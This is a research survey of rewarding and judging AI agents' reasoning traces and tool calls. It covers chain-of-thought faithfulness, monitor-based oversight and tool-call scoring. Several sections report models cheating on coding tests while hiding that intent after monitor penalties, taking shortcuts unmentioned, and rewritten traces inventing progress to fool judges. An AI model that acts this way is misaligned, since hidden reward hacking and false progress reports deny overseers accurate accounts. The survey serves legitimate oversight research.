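A plausible trace may not show why the agent acted as it did. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what produced the behavior. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint on average 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

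The same researchers also trained a model in six environments with a planted loophole. It learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These models date from early 2025 and could answer many of the questions without much reasoning, so they didn't need the trace to reach those answers.

The link between written reasoning and action can be much tighter when an agent needs its reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small Qwen models on 114 and 104 pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. When the models wrote their own reasoning, they moved the unlocked file in 45 and 41 pairs and never moved the locked one. The experimenters then swapped each model's reasoning between the two versions. With reasoning written for an unlocked file, the models moved the locked file in 43 and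 41 pairs. When the reasoning stayed the same and the history changed, the decision changed in at most two pairs.

This helps explain why an agent acted, but it is a warning for scoring whether the action was right, because the models followed their reasoning even when the history contradicted it. A trace can accurately reflect the agent's decision and still get the facts wrong. The airline's agent makes the same kind of error when it relies on its own sentence about the purchase date over the record it has just read.

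It is also hard to tell which part of a trace affects the agent's action. When the experimenters edited just the explicit statements about the lock, the move changed in only one pair. A scorer that checked those statements would have been checking text that hardly affected the action.

Planning researchers have gone further and asked whether a trace has to mean anything at all. *Beyond A∗* (2024) trained transformers on the step-by-step records of A∗, a classic search algorithm for finding an optimal plan. On unseen tasks, these models found optimal plans more often than a larger model trained on ten times as many examples that contained only solutions. This suggests that the models trained on traces had learned to search.

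Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested that conclusion in *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025). They also trained transformers on records of A∗ searches through mazes, and wrote a program to check whether each trace was a valid run of the algorithm. Models trained only on correct traces still produced invalid ones on the way to correct solutions. The group then trained models on corrupted traces unrelated to the mazes they were paired with. Performance stayed about the same, and it improved on some unfamiliar kinds of problem.

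The extra tokens may help for reasons other than their meaning, for instance by giving the model more computation before it answers. The result comes from small models trained from scratch on one type of puzzle, and it probably doesn't fully carry over to agents that reason in ordinary language. In *Computation, Not Memory*, the content of the reasoning clearly mattered. But the maze experiments show that a trace can be useful without being meaningful. A scorer therefore can't assume that a valid-looking trace produced the plan, or that an invalid trace means the plan is bad.

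Agents can also learn a good deal from actions without a written trace. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained small models to imitate a stronger model's actions while leaving the space for reasoning empty. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, this raised one model's success rate from 7% to 18% and a larger model's from 12% to 25%. When the trained models were later allowed to reason, they did so in their own style but acted like the stronger model.

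### How an agent's account sways a judge

The text-only bound does not apply to a judge that sees the actions and results as well as the trace, at least for facts that the results contain. Such a judge can still give the trace too much weight. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured this with 800 trajectories from web-browsing agents. A language model rewrote the reasoning at each step, while the actions and screenshots stayed the same. Nine models judged whether the agent had completed its task. Only the reasoning differed, so any systematic change in the verdicts came from it.

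In one task, the agent had to book a hot-spring hotel from March 30 but clicked on March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged the original trajectory a failure. It judged the same clicks a success after the trace was rewritten to include "I've successfully selected March 30, 2025 as the check-in date."

The rewrites used five strategies. Two changed only the style, making the reasoning sound either more confident or more careful. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming imaginary problems with the website, or redefining the task without saying so. Inventing progress had the largest effect, raising the false-positive rate (the share of failed trajectories that a judge passes) by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. GPT-4o's rate almost doubled, and GPT-4o reversed 41.8% of the failure verdicts it had originally got right. Confident style alone added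 5 to 10 points.

Other judges' rates rose by fewer points when the trace blamed the website. The increase was 7.5 points for o4-mini and 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, though o4-mini's rate more than doubled. A judge's accuracy on the original traces did not predict how well it would resist, but judges with stronger visual reasoning were harder to fool. All nine judges are models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

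A judge could also have been misled because it misread the screenshots and relied on the text instead. When written captions replaced the screenshots, invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots, so misreading the screenshots explains at most part of the effect.

Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase caused by invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. Strong warnings, or removing the reasoning altogether, also reduced the share of real successes that judges recognized by 10 to 20 points. The paper concludes that these measures mostly make judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress.

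These rewrites were deliberate, but a policy can learn to produce misleading traces without any intent. In a smaller test from the same paper, two agents attempted 50 web tasks, one told to report problems plainly and the other told to play them down. Their true success rates were nearly identical, but two judges overestimated the second agent's rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points. If such a judge supplied the reward, training would favor playing problems down.

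### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Judges also miss errors in the tool calls themselves. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes judges that miss wrong argument values or calls to tools that don't exist, and judges that prefer longer trajectories even when the extra steps add nothing.

This kind of oversight does more harm when the policy makes it too. Suppose the policy and the judge both wrongly treat tickets as refundable for a week. The judge scores four attempts at the flight task. In two, the agent asks the customer before canceling, and in the other two it cancels at once and promises a refund. The judge penalizes the question as needless delay and scores the attempts 0, 0, 1 and 1. GRPO then gives the careful attempts an advantage of −1 and the careless ones +1, so training makes the mistake more likely.

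A judge that shares a misconception with the policy will tend to reward the same mistake every time, whereas random errors would partly cancel out over many attempts. This is a particular risk when the judge is a copy of the policy or was trained on much of the same data.

Blind spots become more important as training goes on, even if the policy and the judge start with different ones. Suppose a policy makes 10 errors in every 100 steps and the judge catches 8. If training removes those 8, the judge will report no errors even though 2 remain. Judges of agents also tend to give too many positive labels to begin with, so a report of no errors is even less informative.

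### What happens when training rewards the trace

Once a trace's score becomes part of the reward, training starts to change what the model writes in the trace. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) demonstrated this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model, GPT-4o, monitored the reasoning for an intention to cheat, which the first model often stated openly. When the researchers penalized reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating.

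Google later ran into a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced the safety work for Google's newest model, which included an analysis of a small earlier training run. In that run, a penalty meant for shortcuts in the model's solutions also reached its written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report:

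| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behavior got worse. As a rough illustration, if the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start would become 1,260 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned would roughly quadruple, from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in such talk. But the runs were small, and the exact numbers may not hold for other models.

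Accidentally grading a little of a model's reasoning during training doesn't always do visible harm. OpenAI discovered that this had happened in some training runs for models it had released, and its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, an observer's ability to detect properties of a model's behavior such as an intent to cause harm. OpenAI could not rule out subtler effects and still aims to keep reasoning out of the grading.

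Keeping the trace away from the grader doesn't fully protect it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that a reward that measures the wrong thing can make reasoning less monitorable. It also notes that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded output, so pressure on one can affect the other. However, earlier studies had found that reasoning sometimes becomes more monitorable early in training on checkable answers. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested this across several model families and found that the effect depends strongly on the training data, especially their diversity.

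There is also evidence that the right reward can improve a trace. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a way to reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without a monitor or labels. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case through training against a monitor, and it improved monitorability in all three.

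So the damage comes from particular kinds of reward, such as a penalty for admitting something, and not from every reward applied to the reasoning. But Bakker and Anwar's reward solves a different problem from scoring steps. If an agent falsely writes "The customer bought this ticket today, so it is refundable" and then cancels the booking, that sentence would do well under their reward because it is very informative about what the agent does next.

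### Why planning makes this acute

A plan can consist entirely of sensible steps and still be impossible to carry out. In classical planning, each action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which must hold before it runs. It also adds some facts to the state and deletes others:

*s*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ₋₁ without the facts *a*ᵢ deletes) plus the facts *a*ᵢ adds.

A plan is valid if pre(*a*ᵢ) holds in *s*ᵢ₋₁ for every step *i* and the goal holds in the final state. Whether a step is valid therefore depends on everything that earlier steps did.

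Suppose an agent has to archive a report and back up the files, and it proposes the following:

1. Unlock the report.
2. Run the backup, which locks every file it copies.
3. Move the report to the archive.

Step 3 fails because step 2 has locked the report again. If the agent swaps steps 2 and 3, the plan works. Both plans contain the same three sentences, so a scorer that rates the wording of each sentence separately gives them the same scores. To distinguish the plans, the scorer has to track whether the report is locked at each step.

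A capable model can check preconditions from the text of a three-step plan, but small errors add up over a longer one. If a scorer judges each precondition correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps of a plan right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This assumes that the text mentions every effect. If the agent doesn't know that a backup locks files, nothing it writes will reveal the problem.

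The lock experiments in *Computation, Not Memory* suggest that agents find this hard too. In one set of tests where the lock changed partway through the history, written reasoning cut the number of times the agent moved a currently locked file from 98 to 7. But the number of times it moved a currently unlocked file stayed at 12 or 13. The reasoning apparently made the agent more cautious without helping it notice when a move had become possible. A scorer that rewarded careful-sounding reasoning would have given credit for the caution without detecting the missed moves.

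Software that simulates the actions doesn't have this difficulty, which is why planners can serve as a source of step labels.

### The case for reading the trace

The trace is still useful because it can help distinguish the intentions behind identical actions. An agent that deletes a log file may be freeing disk space or hiding a mistake, and the tool call looks the same in both cases. In tests by Baker and colleagues, a monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* likewise describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

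Traces also help with ordinary judging and teaching. In *Gaming the Judge*, the share of successes that o4-mini recognized fell by about 13 points without the honest reasoning, probably because clicks alone are hard to interpret. In *CoT-Proxy*, adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised the smaller student's score from 18% to 35%, well above what it had achieved by learning from the actions alone.

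Reading a trace for oversight also differs from rewarding it. A monitor's alarm puts no direct training pressure on the model's next trace if it only prompts a person to investigate, but if it lowers the reward, training favors traces that don't set it off. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend investing in monitoring traces alongside other safety methods, but they call it imperfect and possibly fragile, and ask developers to consider how their training choices affect it.

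How long the opportunity will last is uncertain. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that several frontier models were surprisingly poor at controlling their written reasoning when asked to, and took this as good news for monitoring. In the open models it tested, more training after the initial stage made this control weaker. By November, the outlook had changed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, measured two things:

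- **Capability without a chain of thought** is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The more it can do, the less a monitor is sure to see.
- **Controllability** is how well a model can shape its reasoning on request. A model with more control could more easily keep something out of it.

Wang and colleagues found that base models that predict text better can also do more without written reasoning, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to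 monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also concludes from the institute's own pre-release tests that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

Wang and colleagues rightly call their two measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing down its reasoning may still write it down, and a model that can shape its written reasoning may never do so to mislead anyone. The trend is therefore better evidence of how much a clean trace proves than of how often traces are misleading today.

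An admission in the trace remains strong evidence that something is wrong, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that all is well, and is getting weaker. This one-sided signal is still useful for oversight, because every admission caught helps. A step reward also has to identify the good steps, and for that the trace is more useful as a list of claims to check. For example, the claim "The customer bought this ticket today" can be checked against the date in the booking record.

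## What can tool-call records verify?

Checking an agent's claims requires a source the agent did not write. The most readily available is the tool-call record, which lists each call with its arguments and result. A program can answer some questions exactly from this record, such as whether a call ran, but others still require judgment, such as whether the agent understood the result.

### Who writes the record

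*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which the model writes a tool's name and arguments in a marked block. Software outside the model parses the block, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation history. The record is therefore good evidence of what the agent requested and what the tool returned, as long as the agent can't tamper with the log. It does not show that the result is true, since a search engine can return an inaccurate page.

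Tool-call records can include requests that were never carried out. The search agents in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) can put several queries in one call, but the software runs only the first and reports that it ignored the rest. A reward that counted requested queries would give credit for searches that never ran.

### Six checks on a call

The checks below go from the easiest to automate to the hardest.

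| Check | Example of what it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The call parses | A missing bracket | Anything about the content |
| It fits the tool's schema | An unknown tool, or text where a number belongs | A well-formed value that is wrong, such as another customer's booking number |
| The software permits it | An action outside the agent's permissions | Rules that exist only in a written policy |
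| It runs without error | A file that doesn't exist | A successful call that does the wrong thing |
| It returns relevant content | Search results about the wrong person | Relevant content that the agent ignores or misreads |
| The agent uses the result correctly | A later statement that contradicts the result | Facts that no call retrieved, and calls that the agent should have made |

A program can check a tool call's syntax, schema, permissions and errors without interpreting the task. Checking relevance and correct use usually requires a language model or a comparison written for the particular task, because both depend on meaning.

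In the flight example, all four calls pass the first five checks, and a reward based on return codes would give every call full marks. Only the check on how the agent uses the calls' results finds the fault.

An agent can make a bad tool call and still complete its task. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 coding-agent trajectories for hallucinated tool calls, which rest on unfounded assumptions about the environment. At least one appeared in 46.6% of the failed trajectories and 32.3% of the successful ones. Among trajectories with at least one such call, the failed ones averaged 5.3 and the successful ones 3.1. Penalizing these calls at the step level is reasonable, but rejecting every trajectory that contains one would discard nearly a third of the successful ones.

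### Comparing claims with the record

The agent's false sentence in the flight example can be tested in three steps:

1. Turn "The customer bought this ticket today" into a condition: the purchase date is today's date.
2. Find the purchase date in the result of the booking lookup.
3. Compare the dates. They are three days apart, so the claim is false.

The comparison is exact, and confident wording doesn't affect it. The weak point is translating the sentence into a condition, which usually takes a language model. The model might pick the wrong field, such as the travel date. If the agent had skipped the booking lookup, the right verdict would be "unsupported" rather than "false".

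There is also nothing to compare with the tool-call records when an agent writes no claims. A developer can instead write a rule that tests the action directly, for instance by computing the hours since purchase before any cancellation, but every policy that matters needs its own rule.

Tool-call records can most easily verify whether the agent used a tool at all. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) checked failed runs of 13 models for fabricated tool use, roughly a confident answer without a successful tool call. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are older models, and the figures are not rates across all runs.

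The software that ran the agents contributed to these failures. In 462 of the 469 failed runs where a proprietary model made no tool call, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same output. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before running the action, so the answer stated only the result that the model expected. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native function-calling interface. A developer who sees many fabricated results should therefore check the software before adding a penalty to the reward.

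### Scoring a call against a reference

If the training data include a correct call for each step, a program can reward the agent for matching it. ToolRL scores three parts of the match separately. *G* stands for the reference calls and *P* for the agent's calls:

- **Tool names:** *r*_name = |names in both *G* and *P*| / |names in either|.
- **Argument names:** *r*_param is the same ratio for the argument names of each reference call and the agent's matching call, added up over the reference calls.
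- **Argument values:** *r*_value is the number of reference arguments for which the agent gave exactly the right value.

If there are several calls, the program pairs them in the way that gives the highest total. It then rescales the total to a range from −3 to 3:

*R*_correct = 6 × (*r*_name + *r*_param + *r*_value) / *S*_max − 3,

where *S*_max is the highest possible total. A separate format reward adds 1 if the output has the required structure.

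Suppose the reference call books a flight and has three arguments: passenger, flight number and date. The highest total is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. An agent that gets only the date wrong scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so *R*_correct is 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8. A binary reward would give this agent the same score as one that called no tool.

Qian and colleagues used GRPO to train models on this reward, with 4,000 examples from three tool-use datasets. They report a 17% improvement over the base models and 15% over models fine-tuned to imitate examples.

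Adding up the parts has a flaw that *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls credit leakage. Suppose the agent cancels the flight instead of booking it, but gives the right passenger, flight number and date. Under the formula it gets 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, the same score as the agent that booked the wrong date.

MATCH gives credit for arguments only if the tool is right. A correct tool name earns 0.4, a correct set of argument names adds 0.3, and correct values add another 0.3. A call with only the date wrong now scores 0.7, and a call to the wrong tool scores 0. *ToolSample* (2025) had already made the score for argument names depend on the tool name.

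Liu and colleagues compared several rewards on the ToolRL training set, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model. They tested the results on BFCL and on API-Bank, another benchmark for tool-using models. These are the overall accuracies, in percent:

| Training | API-Bank | BFCL V3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 42.0 |
| Imitation of the 4,000 examples | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| Binary reward | 60.5 | 53.9 |
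| ToolRL's additive reward | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| MATCH's gated reward | 66.7 | 59.6 |
| MATCH's gated reward, with examples chosen by difficulty | 72.2 | 62.9 |

Finer scoring clearly beats a binary reward here. The gate adds about two points, and much of MATCH's remaining lead depends on combining the gate with a better choice of training examples. With examples chosen by difficulty, adding argument names to a reward for tool names alone also raised the API-Bank score from 64.2% to 69.5%.

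MATCH does not penalize extra calls. An agent that booked three different dates would get full marks if one of them was right. ToolRL's formula also does not penalize extra calls when they use the same tool.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, also score the action against a reference, but they deliberately leave the thought before it unscored. Their reward for a step is

*r* = (1 if the format is right, otherwise 0) × similarity(action, reference action).

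The similarity is twice the total length of the matching text, divided by the combined length of the two actions. GRPO still updates the thought and the action together, so thoughts that lead to better-matching actions become more likely. The agent can reason in any way that produces the right call, and its reasoning isn't rewarded for sounding convincing.

DeepTool's agents mostly solve mathematics problems by writing code. He and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 8,000 synthetic examples, some with deliberately injected errors for the agent to recover from, and then applied the step reward. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 3.2% to 38.3%, and training with the step reward then raised it to 40.4%. The second stage helped more on MATH500 (70.4% to 84.7%) but lowered the score on AMC 2023, another competition set (68.1% to 64.0%). The group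 compared its results with other published methods but did not train the same fine-tuned model on final answers alone, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from scoring individual steps.

### Does matching punish valid alternatives?

The main objection to these rewards is that agents can reach the same result by different routes, while the reference contains only one. One especially strict baseline in *SpaceTools* (2025) gives a reward of 1 only if the tool name and every argument exactly match a call that Claude made. It gives 0 to any other call, even an equally good one, and never runs the tools during training.

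Partial credit softens the penalty, but text similarity is a poor measure of whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Suppose an agent has to compute the price of 4 pens at £1.50 each, and the reference code is `4 * 1.5`. DeepTool's formula, counted in characters, gives the wrong calculation `4 + 1.5` a score of 0.86 and the correct calculation `1.5 * 4` a score of 0.43.

There are several replies to the objection:

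- **Standardize before comparing.** MATCH puts calls into a standard form first, so differences in layout don't count. This cannot recognize two different calls that have the same effect.
- **Test whether the habit does harm.** Qian and colleagues report that their models also do well on tasks where the agent can call tools freely and only the final outcome matters. Matching therefore doesn't prevent flexible tool use, although it may still slow its development.
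- **Compare effects.** Running both pieces of code would show that `4 * 1.5` and `1.5 * 4` give the same result. For tools that change something, a program can compare the resulting database states.
- **Drop the reference.** A trained judge can assess whether a call was useful without knowing which call someone else made.

Matching seems best suited to tools with a few precisely defined arguments, such as a booking function. It is much less suitable for code and search queries because an agent can write them in many equally good ways.

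### Judging calls without a reference

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, address how to assign credit to tool calls when there is no reference call to compare them with. In their example, an agent has to name the paternal grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille. It sensibly searches for his father and finds the right name, but then gives the father as the answer. Training only on the outcome makes both the sensible search and the mistake less likely.

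Their Tool-call Reward Model (TRM) scores each call after seeing its result. To create training labels, DeepSeek-R1 answered questions with a search tool and then reviewed its own trajectories. It gave each call two binary scores:

label = necessity × quality.

Necessity is 1 if the call made real progress toward the answer, and quality is 1 if the agent used the tool properly. A pointless search therefore gets 0 even if its query is well written. Using both scores gave the best results. Using only quality led to too many calls. Using only necessity reduced the number of calls, but not always helpfully.

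A TRM with 3 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 labeled trajectories, improved average accuracy over outcome-only training by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points in all eight comparisons. The comparisons covered search and code-assisted mathematics, with two model sizes for each task and both PPO and GRPO. For example, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with GRPO rose from 46.9% to 48.6%.

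The method only slightly reduces the penalty on good calls in failed attempts. With GRPO, Ma and colleagues give the normalized tool score a weight of 0.01. In a group of four attempts with one success, each failure has an outcome advantage of −0.58. If a failed attempt's only search scores one standard deviation above average for its turn, the search's tokens get about −0.57 instead, so training still makes that search less likely. Larger weights made the policy overemphasize tool use, and normalizing all the tool scores in a group together encouraged it to make fewer calls.

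### Turning retrieved facts into rewards

For search agents, the record also contains the evidence for the answer. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) uses this evidence to estimate which steps helped. Its method, FactAgent, works as follows:

1. **Extract facts.** After a search, the agent can take an "assert" step, which writes facts from the results into a store. Each has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "James Butler – hit – Richard Grant".
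2. **Group equivalent facts.** The policy makes six attempts at each question. A program merges facts that mean the same thing, using a measure of similarity in meaning. Extra rules keep facts apart if they differ in a number or a negation.
3. **Estimate each fact's utility.** If a fact appears in *N* attempts and *S* of those succeed, its estimated success rate is *P* = (*S* + 0.5) / (*N* + 1). The added constants keep one lucky attempt from producing an extreme value. The fact's utility is *V* = *P* − the success rate of all six attempts.
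4. **Reward changes in the store.** The store's value is Φ = tanh(sum of *V* over its distinct facts), where tanh keeps the value between −1 and 1. An assert step earns the change in Φ, so repeating a fact in other words earns nothing.
5. **Share the credit.** The search that found the fact gets 20% of this reward, and the assert step keeps 80%.

The result, multiplied by 0.5, is added to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

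Suppose three of the six attempts at the La Trémoille question succeed, so the overall success rate is 0.5. Four attempts record the father's name, and three of those succeed. Then *P* = 3.5/5 = 0.7 and *V* = +0.2. An attempt that records this fact first earns tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.197, of which 0.158 goes to the assert step and 0.039 to the search. The other two attempts record a fact about his wife, and both fail, so that fact has *P* = 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17 and *V* ≈ −0.33.

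FactAgent reached an average exact-match accuracy of 51.2% on seven question sets with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 48.0% for the best baseline. Without the step rewards, it scored 40.5%. That drop probably overstates how much step rewards help in general, because Search-R1, an outcome-trained agent with an ordinary history, scored 43.2%. FactAgent's unusual workflow seems particularly hard to learn from final answers alone. Each training step took about 231 seconds, slightly longer than the 225 seconds for standard GRPO.

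These utilities measure association with success, and the calculation doesn't check whether a fact is true or whether the retrieved page supports it. In the example, a necessary fact that all six attempts find gets a utility of 0, because finding it doesn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. When every attempt fails, a fact that appears in only one of them gets *P* = 0.5/2 = 0.25, and so a utility of +0.25, even though there is no evidence that it helped.

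### Valid reasoning and supported reasoning

*PRO-Step* checks the evidence more directly. In one of its examples, a baseline agent answers a question about Vernon Sewell using information about John Sewell. Even if the agent's reasoning were valid, its answer would lack support. An agent can also retrieve the right page and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The rubric therefore covers both reasoning and evidence. A step must keep people and relations straight and either extract something useful or identify what is missing. An answer must follow from the retrieved documents, and anything the agent adds from its own knowledge counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The judge explains its verdict in writing but gives only one label, so a score of 0 doesn't by itself distinguish bad logic from missing support. Later steps can still be judged good after a bad one, because the agent can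 recover with a better search.

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, used this rubric to label 109,664 steps. An 8-billion-parameter PRM trained on these labels then helped choose pairs of better and worse steps for training the policy. Average exact-match accuracy on five question sets was 34.5%, compared with 32.7% when only final answers determined the pairs. The share of correct answers reached through at least one flawed intermediate step fell from 40.3% to 26.8%. However, QwQ-32B also judged whether those steps were flawed, which favors a policy trained on its standards.

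An audit of the labels shows that such judgments are more reliable when there is a query or an answer to compare with the documents. Claude Opus 4.7 relabeled 500 steps with the same rubric and agreed with QwQ-32B on 91% of answers, 77% of searches and 56% of steps that contained only reasoning. Agreement on the reasoning steps was only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.12).

### Learning from logs without reasoning

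Many useful logs contain no reasoning. When a person completes a task on a computer, software can record the clicks and calls but not the thoughts behind them. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a plausible thought for each recorded action. This step does not test whether the thought would lead an agent to take the action.

*On Learning to Think with Action Process Reward Models* adds such a test. Its method, Act-PRM, treats the thoughts as hidden variables. The model writes several possible thoughts before a recorded action, and each thought earns a reward according to how likely it makes that action:

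reward for a thought = likelihood of the recorded action, given the history and the thought.

The model trains on these rewards and then writes new thoughts, in a repeated cycle known as expectation-maximization. Suppose a human airline agent looked up the booking and then asked the customer whether to go ahead without a refund. The thought "The ticket is three days old, so it is not refundable" makes that question likely, so it earns a higher reward than "The customer bought this ticket today", which makes the question unlikely.

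On text-based games and tool-calling benchmarks, Act-PRM matched or exceeded fine-tuning on complete reasoning traces and clearly beat imitating the actions alone. Like Bakker and Anwar's reward, Act-PRM's reward measures whether a thought predicts an action, regardless of whether the thought is true, so it matters that the logs came from successful trajectories.

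## How do executable tests become step rewards?

An executable test runs the program after an agent edits it and reports pass or fail. The record of the edit shows what the agent changed, but not whether the program now works. Unlike a comparison with reference code, a test accepts any program that behaves correctly on the inputs it tries.

Tests are hard to turn into step rewards because they normally judge finished code. Half a function usually won't run, and a turn in which the agent only reads a file changes no test results. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, notes that the quality of the final outcome can be measured in software tasks, but the correctness of a trajectory is ill-defined. Researchers have tried many ways to build rewards from execution. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) covers more than 50 papers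 and lists tests, coverage (which lines a test runs) and execution traces as sources for these rewards.

Developers can turn test results into step rewards in three main ways. They can complete unfinished code and test the completions, run a whole program at each stage and give the results to a scorer, or reward changes in the share of tests passed.

### Completing unfinished code

In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) adapted the Monte Carlo continuations used in mathematics by treating each line of code as a step. To label the opening lines of a program, they had the policy finish the program up to 20 times and ran the problem's unit tests on each version. They labeled the opening correct if any version passed all the tests.

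A binary search finds the first bad line. In a five-line example, some completion of the first three lines passes the tests, so the search moves on to the first four. No completion of those passes, so lines 1 to 3 get +1 and lines 4 and 5 get −1. This works because if no completion of the first four lines can pass, no completion of all five can either. For a 60-line program, the search needs at most 6 checks of up to 20 completions each, or 120 in total, instead of the 1,200 needed to check after every line.

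The labels depend on the policy's ability as well as on the code. Suppose an opening is sound, but the problem is so hard that the policy finishes it correctly only 2% of the time. The chance that all 20 completions fail, giving the sound opening a label of −1, is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

Dai and colleagues trained a PRM on these labels and used it in two ways during reinforcement learning with PPO. It gave the policy a reward after each line, and it served as the starting point for PPO's value model, which predicts future reward from each point in the text. These are the shares of LiveCodeBench programming problems solved, in percent:

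| Use of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (final tests only) | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| Line rewards | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| Starting point for the value model | 29.6 | 28.2 |
| Both | 30.1 | 29.8 |

Line rewards alone added about one point, and both uses together added about two. These gains depended on selecting the PRM's training data carefully. When the PRM was trained on all the labeled programs, Doubao-Lite scored 26.9%, worse than with no PRM. The 29.8% score came from training the PRM only on programs that failed at first but had an opening the policy could complete successfully.

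The PRM also introduced new ways to exploit the reward. The policy could collect more reward by writing more lines, so the team divided each line's reward by the number of lines. The policy could still earn easy credit by writing comments, until the team labeled them 0.

### Treating a function as the step

Code is awkward to judge line by line, because a long program has hundreds of lines and few mean much alone. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model to divide its program into functions and treats each function as a step. The main function comes first and sets out the strategy, and helper functions follow. In the paper's example, which finds the median of two sorted arrays, the main function runs a binary search, one helper finds the values on either side of a split, and another checks whether the split is correct.

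The main function can't run until its helpers exist, so FunPRM still gets its labels from sampled completions. It then corrects them using finished programs, whose labels come directly from unit tests:

1. Update the PRM once on the current labels for partial programs.
2. Measure its error on finished programs.
3. Adjust the partial-program labels in the direction that would have reduced that error.

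This makes the labels more useful for predicting which finished programs pass. It doesn't directly check whether each function is correct.

Zhang and colleagues used the PRM to choose among eight programs per problem. On 454 LiveCodeBench problems, this improved the scores of four base models by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points over no selection, and by 0.9 to 2.7 points over selection with an outcome reward model. On a smaller set of 131 problems, it raised the score of o4-mini, a stronger model, from 77.1% to 80.9%. Selection with the outcome reward model scored 79.4%, two problems fewer than FunPRM. Removing either the division into functions or the label correction lowered the score by about one problem, so this test is weak evidence about which part of the design matters. Zhang and colleagues used the PRM only for selection, so they did not test whether a policy would learn more from function-level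 rewards.

### Running the code at every stage

The second route avoids guessing how unfinished code might end. *CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores the thoughts a model writes before a program, but only after the model has turned them into code and run it.

The training labels come from a tree of thoughts. Programs are generated from its branches and run on private tests, and each thought's label is the average pass rate of all the programs derived from it. In the paper's example, three programs from one branch pass 52%, 0% and 10% of the tests, so the label is 0.21. The scorer is then trained to predict these labels from the problem, the thoughts, the code and the results of a separate set of public tests.

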